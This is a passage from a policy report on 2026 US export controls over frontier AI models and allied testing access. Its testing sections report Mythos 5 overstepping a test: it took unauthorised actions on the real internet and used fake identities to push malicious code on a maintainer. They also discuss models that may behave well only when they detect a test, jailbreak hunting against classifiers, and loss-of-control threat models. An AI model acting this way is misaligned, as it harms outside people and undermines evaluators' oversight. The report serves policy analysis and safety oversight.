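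Kessler later connected the voluntary process to the export powers. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That gives companies a strong incentive to take part. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had let the government test Fable before its launch and had received approval to deploy it. If so, Anthropic cooperated and still faced a licence requirement three days after the launch.

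### The unpublished framework

The detailed framework was due by 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft and that a White House official said the government had met the deadline. On 4 August, officials presented the framework to those three companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House did not plan to publish the framework.

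Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies carry out the 30-day review, during which the developer stores the model in a high-security environment, limits its employees' access and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. The sources could not say whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

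That last gap matters most to allies. A British minister could not learn from any public document whether AISI might see a covered model early, or what the institute would have to do to qualify. Firms that officials had not briefed had a similar problem. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

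The White House had still not released the document by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages that month, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government later refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

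### The chip rule of November 2026

On 19 November, BIS showed that it could restrict remote use through a public rule. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in third countries. BIS already required a licence to ship such chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, but renting computing power doesn't involve shipping a chip to the renter. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get round the existing restrictions.

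The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined computing capacity. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data-centre owner in Malaysia that starts renting large amounts of capacity to a Chinese firm may need a licence for chips it already has (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

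This design largely avoids the difficulty with the Anthropic letter. BIS attached the licence to the chips, which are physical goods shipped across a border, so it did not have to claim that renting computing power is an export. The same method would not easily stop foreigners using Fable when it runs in an American data centre, because neither the chips nor the weights need to leave the country.

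The November rule is also public and applies to every supplier. A British company can read it, see that it concerns customers from particular countries, and check the threshold. But the rule took effect on the day BIS published it, and the comment period runs afterwards, until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about earlier remote access "contestable".

### Legal objections to the June order

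Just Security's analysis, published before the letter leaked, assumed that the Commerce Department was using its power over activities that might help to develop weapons of mass destruction. A general-purpose chatbot would have been hard to connect to that purpose. The leaked letter instead relies on the military-intelligence section, which does not require any link to such weapons. Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence agencies might use them. But the section concerns a limited set of countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person, as the order does. The government's best reply is that a Chinese or Russian agency could easily evade a narrower ban by opening an account through a front company in an allied country.

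Critics also objected to the secrecy. The letter gave no reasons for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials can fairly answer that publicly describing a jailbreak would help attackers, and that making a public rule would take too long while the model stayed on sale. These are good reasons to keep the technical details private for a time, but they do not explain why the department could not publish the standard it applied. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could use a temporary classification, 0Y521, to publish the technical limits that concern it.

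In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had held the consultation between agencies and given the public notice that the act requires before the government names an emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no review between agencies and said that none was necessary. His explanation covered is-informed letters in general and did not settle whether the emerging-technology power, which Lutnick had also cited, has stricter requirements.

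The free-speech objection reached a court on 23 June, when Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion had built its platform on Fable and asked a federal judge to cancel the order. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that the law protects Fable and its answers as informational materials. The government could reply that this protection belongs to the emergency-powers act, which Lutnick had not used, and that it was restricting what a tool can do rather than the ideas people may express. The reply is more convincing for working attack code than for the legal work that Legion's customers wanted. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so there was probably little left for the judge to block.

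Finally, the order applied to only one company, which was already in litigation with the administration. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, objected that the government had used a mechanism designed for foreign adversaries against a company whose model it had reviewed before launch. Is-informed letters always go to particular companies. Fable may also have been the only model on sale dangerous enough to need one, although Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cybersecurity abilities. The members of Congress asked Lutnick for any test results comparing Fable with its rivals, including open-weight models, which he could not have withdrawn in the same way.

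## The case for national control of the strongest models

Supporters of national control want a government to decide who abroad may use its companies' strongest models, and when. They regard these models as security assets, more like military technology than office software, and don't trust companies to decide who gets them on commercial grounds. US officials acted on this view twice in 2026, first with the June order against foreign users of Fable and Mythos. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the American government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this was because "they're American companies", and that the United States did this with every new frontier model.

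Much of the theory behind this position appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which has peaceful uses but can also kill on a vast scale. They mainly want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. They don't propose withholding models from allies, and they oppose a government project to win a monopoly on advanced AI. Their work therefore supports several of the reasons for control, but not everything Washington did in 2026.

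Nearly all of these reasons hold only if a lead of months matters. Other developers tend to match a model's abilities eventually, so control mostly gives a government a temporary lead, and its value depends on what the government can do with that lead.

### Time to repair one's own systems

In both June and September, American officials justified national control on the grounds that a model good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. If American agencies get the model first, they can find and fix flaws in their own networks before a foreign spy agency can use it to search them. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers have the easier job, because they need only one overlooked flaw to get in, while defenders have to find and fix them all.

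Hendrycks and colleagues add that defenders are often slow to fix software flaws. Operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave known flaws open for years or decades. They may be unable to interrupt the service, or the software's developer may have gone out of business. By contrast, software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is much easier to defend.

This is a good reason to worry about releasing a powerful hacking tool to everyone, but it also shows how little a short delay can achieve. An official told Axios in June that the government might need only a few weeks to strengthen its systems. That could be enough for an agency that actively maintains a classified network, but it would do little for a water company whose supplier no longer exists. Protecting that company could mean withholding the model for years, and by then other developers would probably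 have equivalents.

### Intelligence and military advantage

A spy agency can use a flaw in a foreign network until the network's owner finds and closes it. If only American agencies have the best model for finding flaws, they can find more flaws and use them for longer. They would lose much of this advantage once the networks' owners could use the same model for defence.

Hendrycks and colleagues extend the argument to weapons that don't yet exist. In their terms, a state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overturn nuclear deterrence as well. It might do this by using AI to locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. This argument justifies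 national control only if such weapons are possible and the leading state builds them before its rivals catch up. The abilities that alarmed officials in June were in finding and exploiting software flaws, which is very different from tracking submarines.

Using software flaws to gather intelligence also conflicts with fixing them. Governments and companies around the world run much of the same software, so a flaw that American spies could use in Beijing may also exist in Washington and London. An agency that reports the flaw to the software's maker loses a way into Chinese networks, but keeping it secret leaves American and allied networks exposed.

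Rivals may also react violently to a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage against any AI project that seems likely to give one country control over the others, from covert cyberattacks on its training to missile strikes on its data centres. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think careful management could make it stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also presents deterrence as promising, partly because it would slow both sides down, but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage covertly, states could threaten only missile strikes, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

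### A lead that may grow

A lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI takes over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for research that AI systems carry out without human researchers. They imagine a laboratory running 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the laboratory would fit a decade of development into a year.

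Suppose an American laboratory reaches this point six months before a Chinese one, and its research then runs ten times faster. By the time the Chinese laboratory gets there, the American one has made another five years' worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap in ability has grown tenfold. Hendrycks and colleagues think that such an advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

The calculation assumes that research doesn't stall for lack of chips or slow experiments, and that the Chinese laboratory can't copy the results. It also assumes that the American laboratory keeps control of its own systems. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start the process at full speed. They therefore think the prospect of a growing lead could tempt governments to take terrible risks.

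Barring foreign customers would do little to protect this kind of lead, because the research happens inside the laboratory. It would help mainly if foreign developers would otherwise use the finished model to speed up their own research. That is a good reason to keep the model from a Chinese AI company, but not from a British hospital.

### Theft and copying

A model's maker loses control of it when someone steals the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want AI companies to fix known weaknesses in their computer systems and guard against dishonest employees, though they recognise that strict security slows research. A government could go further and limit how many data centres, especially abroad, hold the weights, since each copy gives thieves another target.

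A rival without a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities by training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale" and recommended defences to American developers, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Senior American officials had already threatened investigations and sanctions in July. The ministry replied that the United States was stigmatising Chinese companies on "groundless pretexts".

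Supporters of control argue that selling a model to the world in effect subsidises imitators, who avoid part of the cost of research. This is only a serious problem if copying is much faster than independent development. If a rival would have reached the same level within a few months, restricting access delays it by little more than that.

### Bargaining power

A government that controls something other countries need can ask for concessions in return for access. Before the June order, British users bought Fable from Anthropic and owed the American government nothing for it. Afterwards, Downing Street had to ask the American administration for an exemption, and the administration could in principle have demanded a concession on trade or defence.

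Trading access for concessions works only if the other country has no good substitute and believes that access will last after it concedes. The evidence that Washington was bargaining in 2026 is thin, because the unnamed officials who dismissed Britain's request in the press did not say what the United States wanted in return. China has been more open about rewarding its partners. Its commerce ministry has promised easier technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

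### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If a model is a national asset, the state has to worry about its maker as well as its foreign users. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal warfare without human control.

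In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. The designation also bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

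The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful because the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was based on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

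Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract. This is not a finding that Anthropic had altered Claude or planned to.

The fear arises from how companies supply models. A missile's maker usually can't change how it works after delivery, but an AI company can train the next version of its model to refuse certain tasks. An army that had built its planning around the model might discover the change during an operation. British ministers have a similar fear about the US government.

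The Pentagon's solution meant giving up one of the strongest models available. Axios pointed out in June that one part of the government considered Anthropic too dangerous for the government to use, while another considered its models too dangerous for foreigners to use. Supporters of control can accept both judgments, since a model may be powerful enough to keep from rivals even if its maker has too much influence over it for the military to rely on it. But banning Claude from the Pentagon's networks made it harder to use one of the best tools for repairing them, and they were among the systems that American officials most wanted to repair.

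### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government also wants control over its companies' most advanced technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. That month, technology analyst Kendra Schaefer discussed on the Trivium China Podcast how Beijing was weighing the security risks of its models against their ability to compete abroad.

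On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The commerce ministry said that hostile groups could use some of the AI technologies to attack critical infrastructure, and that the changes were not aimed at any particular country.

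Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists the technical limits. A large model's core technology would need a licence if its developer used at least 10^26 calculations, if it had at least two trillion parameters (the individual values that make up its weights), or if it ranked among the world's ten most capable. Some AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, would also need one, such as a system that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once and meets standards of speed and consistency. The table below shows how the draft would treat different kinds of AI export.

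| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Banned | Technology for generating malicious code with AI; models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category; high-performance agents built for defence or core government work |
| Licence required | AI-assisted searches for software flaws; models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category; models above the technical limits, if installed abroad |
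| Automatic licence | Releasing AI technology as open source; installing a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad |
| Not covered | Technology already made public; use of a model through websites, apps and programming interfaces |

According to the ministry, the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A programmer in Manchester could therefore keep sending questions to a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but a British company could install an unpublished one on its own machines only if its Chinese supplier got a licence. This test is close to BIS's older guidance on cloud software and the abandoned 2025 American rule on model weights. It is very different from the June order, which cut off foreigners who only wanted to send questions to Fable.

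Beijing published its limits and invited comments until 15 November, while Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was private and took effect at once. The Chinese approach still leaves officials plenty of discretion. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and the ministry can require registration in other cases as it sees fit. Within a week, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

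Like American law, the draft is lenient towards open-weight models. Rong notes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the world's top ten but would be exempt from the controls because its weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than two trillion parameters, would be covered. The exemptions protect the businesses of Chinese developers, which have won foreign users with cheap and often open models.

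The draft gives Beijing more power over the sale of Chinese technology and the companies that own it. Rong connects the draft to Manus, a Chinese AI-agent company that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The interim rules require a company to register before control of listed technology passes to a foreign owner, so officials could learn of a similar deal before it closed.

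### Whether the reasons extend to allies

Critics of the American restrictions say these reasons justify barring adversaries but not allies. Britain is not looking for ways to attack American power stations. If AISI finds a weakness in a new model's safeguards, the developer can fix it before criminals find it. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who want strict controls on dangerous AI, hope to keep "the broader Western world" at the forefront.

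One reply is that secrets leak through partners. Every extra organisation with access brings more employees a foreign agency could recruit and more accounts it could steal. This is a strong argument against sending the weights to many countries, but a much weaker one against letting AISI test a model that stays on Anthropic's computers, where a spy could steal some answers or misuse an account but could not copy the model. The argument also applies to American users. In late June, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, and it is hard to see why all of them would be more secure than one specialised British government institute.

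Officials also argue that American agencies should go first. The White House told Politico that it wanted to secure American systems before companies shared new models with partners, as Stan reported. A government owes its own citizens protection first, and it can reasonably ask domestic companies to help. But American agencies can start early without being the only testers. AISI and the American government both examined Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch. That is hard to reconcile with the official's claim that Washington had reviewed every new frontier model first, unless the American testers had finished before the British began. The better argument for a strict order is that British testers might find a flaw in American systems before the Americans had repaired it, though an ally could report the flaw.

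Finally, supporters of control reply that the restrictions are temporary. The June controls lasted less than three weeks, and a short delay harms an ally much less than a permanent ban. But supporters can't easily dismiss such a delay, because their own case depends on short leads being valuable. If American agencies can make important repairs in a few weeks, a delay of that length denies British agencies the same chance, and an attacker who already has a comparable tool can use the time. A published time limit would make this reply more convincing. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, it promised to work with the government to include foreign partners "as quickly as possible", but gave no date.

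## The case for sharing models with allied governments

Supporters of sharing agree with supporters of national control that the strongest models could do serious damage in the wrong hands and that governments should examine them before public release. But they want trusted allies to examine the models too, and to use the restricted versions early for defence. They argue that a second team of testers finds faults the first team missed, and that allied networks run much of the same software as American ones. They also think a safety claim is more credible if someone other than the model's maker and its home government has checked it.

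British governments have held this position under two prime ministers. Keir Starmer asked for an exemption from the June order, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied on behalf of British testers in the autumn, when Andy Burnham was prime minister. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that its work with AISI and CAISI had produced "key findings" that helped it prevent misuse of its models. In Washington, even the official who defended holding models back from AISI described this as a step before sharing them with partners. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which government gets access to a model first and how long the others wait.

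### How the AI Security Institute works

The British government set up AISI, a research body within DSIT, in November 2023, the month it hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (Stan). It is not a regulator and has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Giving it that power would require legislation, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

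The institute's testers mainly measure what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work. To test its abilities, they run it without some of its safeguards and set it a hard task, such as breaking into a simulated network. To test the safeguards, they leave them on and try to get round them. They tell the company what they find, and if the model is not yet on sale, the company can change the safeguards before any customer uses it.

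Early access also gives testers material that customers never get. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers access to systems at several stages of development, unreleased configurations, early safeguards, classifier data and internal security information. A British official with an ordinary Claude account could not run the same tests, so commercial access is a poor substitute.

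Other countries have copied the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten of them, including France and Japan, and some of these bodies had British help. Several of them, along with some evaluators in the United States, use Inspect, the free software that AISI wrote to run its tests. Institutes that run the same test with the same software can compare results directly, which makes it easier for allies to divide the work.

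### What the tests have found

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Their source is the annual report of DSIT, AISI's parent department, which has an interest in presenting the work as a success. The developers' own accounts are better evidence in one respect, because a company has little reason to exaggerate the faults in its product.

In 2025, Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to spot and block jailbreaks. The two agencies attacked the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic says the agencies found "a range of vulnerabilities" and that it used the findings to strengthen the system.

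The tests of Fable 5 in spring 2026 allow a rough comparison between AISI and other testers. The testers sought a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic offered rewards to outside researchers, who searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding one. The outside organisations it engaged also failed on long tasks. AISI did not find one either, but Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing.

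That was a warning about the safeguards, though not proof that they had failed, and Anthropic launched the model anyway. Three days later, in its statement on the American order, Anthropic accurately said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but it left out AISI's progress. By then, Amazon's researchers had already found a narrower bypass, which both governments, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had apparently missed in thousands of hours of testing. Supporters of sharing can cite this as a reason to have more testers, though it is also a reason not to expect too much from any of them.

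The most detailed public result comes from July 2026, after Mythos 5 had gone to its first vetted users. AISI gave several models a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an AI agent must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately left the agents connected to the internet, as it usually did at the time, and ran Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Fable has.

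On 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. The institute then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found that in ten of them an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

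In one run, Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer did not do so, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs. The figures come from a single exercise, and AISI admitted that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. They therefore do not measure how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use, with its internet access restricted.

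The result still mattered, because Anthropic's automated checks had been more reassuring. When it launched Mythos 5 in June, the company rated the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, as low. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, which presumably included AISI's report of 4 August.

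AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the incident on 23 October. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. This matters to buyers because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test may behave badly at work. A developer has an interest in crediting its training, so a second opinion from a body that does not sell models is useful even if it does not resolve the disagreement.

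### The dispute of September and October 2026

AISI had Mythos 5 by late July, but Anthropic did not give it the next version. On 1 September, the company released Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Outside testing continued without AISI, and the system card names METR, an American research group, as one of the testers.

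Under the restriction, AISI lost access to the version with fewer safeguards and the chance to report faults before the launch. But it could still examine Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 and was on general sale, after the launch like any other customer. Mythos 5.1 also powered Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws, which Anthropic offered to all Enterprise customers. A British bank with that service could apparently have Mythos 5.1 check its software, even though AISI could not test the model directly.

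On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to that week's launches. If Kelly is right, the request could only have kept AISI from seeing the models early, because customers in Britain could already use them.

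Speaking to Politico, a senior official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies" and that the administration wanted to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, but Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far.

The United States was able to make the request because the companies are American, but their nationality does not show that the request was necessary or that British testers are dangerous. The concern about American systems is a better argument, but it applies to only some models and some tests. For example, AISI does not learn about vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's networks by studying whether a model deceives its users.

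Stan reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. Narayan privately lobbied the Americans. On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI models before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

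Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, summarised the *Telegraph*'s report as covering unreleased models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic in September. If Butcher's summary is right, the American restriction may have applied to a laboratory headquartered in London.

There is no sign that Britain secured the reversal by softening its views on regulation. Narayan was due to say in a speech the next day that AI companies must strengthen their security and cannot be left to regulate themselves. He also planned to tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. Burnham had promised at the United Nations to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, while President Trump preferred the industry to police itself.

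#### What the 17 days measure

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's access returned "after 17 days". They cite Politico's report of 24 September for the start and the *Telegraph*'s report of 11 October for the end, so the figure measures the time between the two reports rather than how long AISI went without a model.

AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 lasted longer. The *Telegraph*'s report came 40 days after the model's launch on 1 September, and the institute would normally have started work before the launch. The date of the American request is also uncertain. Butcher writes that the White House acted in September and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had already left AISI out when it released the model on 1 September. Either the request came earlier than Butcher suggests, or Anthropic first withheld the model from AISI for some other reason, perhaps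 because it expected officials to object.

#### Whether the policy covered every new model

The official claimed that the United States had been the first to review every new frontier model. AISI's part in testing Fable before its June launch conflicts with that claim, unless the American testers had already finished. Neither of Anthropic's June announcements describes the American tests as coming first, and both present the tests as parts of one effort. AISI and CAISI had also both tested the classifiers on Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released in 2025.

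More plausibly, the policy was a few months old at most. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In early August, officials presented the unpublished framework for voluntary reviews to the developers. Four weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the first of its models that AISI missed. "Every new frontier model" may have meant every one since the summer. Without a published text to check, British officials could not know whether the policy was settled or new.

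### Allied access in December 2026

In its October reversal, the administration told American developers that they could share unreleased models with AISI, but it did not require them to, and Britain still cannot compel them. Neither The Straits Times nor Butcher names a model that AISI received as a result. The investigations of 23 October show that models newer than Mythos 5 had by then gone through tests like the one in July, but some were already on sale, so this does not establish that AISI saw any of them before release.

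Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November on terms that appear more open to foreigners than those for Mythos 5.1, which it had at first offered only to American organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with "beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedical research" to apply through two verification programmes, which the company had recently expanded. The invitation is based on the applicant's purpose and does not mention nationality, so a cancer laboratory in Cambridge could apply. However, Anthropic decides whom to approve, and the invitation does not guarantee a place to AISI or any other allied agency.

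The European Union took longer to get Mythos than Britain did. On 10 September, the European Commission confirmed that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 and would evaluate its cyber abilities and defences, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that talks over access took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 10 September, American organisations had been using a newer version, Mythos 5.1, for nine days.

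BDM's account also complicates the earlier report that ENISA lost access to Mythos in June. If the agency was still negotiating between April and September, it may have had only limited access before the order, or an agreement that had not taken effect.

Canada's government obtained Mythos in early June, three months before ENISA, but the American order followed within two weeks. Canada and Japan each have their own testing institute. In May 2024, both countries, Australia and the European Union agreed with Britain and the United States to link their work on AI safety. The agreement covers scientific cooperation and gives none of them a right to a restricted model. The October reversal reportedly concerned only AISI, so it did not help Japanese, Canadian or Australian testers whom a developer might also have wanted to include.

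An ally's access has thus depended on the company offering the model, the American administration tolerating the offer, and the ally having a body with the staff and computers to use it. Britain has the strongest testing body of these allies, but still lost access when the administration objected. An ally with a less well-staffed body might get permission but be unable to do much with the model.

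### Proposals for stable sharing

The G7 representatives who proposed a "trusted partners" scheme in June wanted a list of approved countries or companies. The American voluntary review already provides for trusted partners, though it is unclear whether a foreign government could be one. If the White House publicly listed AISI as a trusted partner, the institute could plan its work around each launch, and companies would not have to guess whether officials objected to sharing a model with it. But an administration could easily remove names from the list unless it also committed to giving notice and reasons.

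Joint testing would avoid the question of which government tests a model first. AISI and CAISI have already examined the same classifiers, and evaluators in both countries use Inspect. The two bodies could divide the tests, receive the model on the same day and send one report to the developer. If a British tester found a flaw that affected American networks, American officials would learn of it at once. Joint testing would suit tests of safeguards and deception better than tests against classified systems, which neither country is likely to open to the other's staff.

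A memorandum could record such an arrangement. The AI Security Institute says it has one with Google DeepMind on research, and the British and American governments signed one on AI testing in April 2024. Memoranda are quick to write but usually not legally binding, and the 2024 one did not prevent the request of September 2026.

A treaty could bind both governments, but newer models would be released long before it was negotiated. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. A useful treaty would therefore have to guarantee a procedure, such as a limit on how many days American agencies may test a model alone, rather than name particular models. That limit would also meet the main objection to the American request, which was that it had no published end date.

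Britain could act alone by making early access for AISI a legal condition of selling a frontier model in the country. This would turn voluntary access into a legal duty, but the American government would still have power over the companies. If it told Anthropic to withhold a model that British law required the company to hand over, Anthropic could obey both governments only by not selling the model in Britain. The law would work only as long as developers valued the British market enough to accept the delay, or could persuade the American government to give way.

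Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on early access. They want it to help British firms that test AI products, and to research neglected problems such as how to identify an AI agent and trace what it does. They think its independence from both AI superpowers would make it an "honest broker". Their proposal would make the institute less vulnerable to another American request, but it would not replace AISI's work on Fable's safeguards, which required access before the launch.

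#### The Paris Call

The broadest agreement so far is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promise outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. After an incident like the one in July, for example, an alert could let other testers disconnect their systems from the internet without waiting for a published report.

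The promise on testing is much weaker. A company can decide that an outside test is not appropriate, and the Paris Call sets no deadline for giving testers a model. It also sets no common limits on risk, so two signatories could make opposite release decisions based on the same test result.

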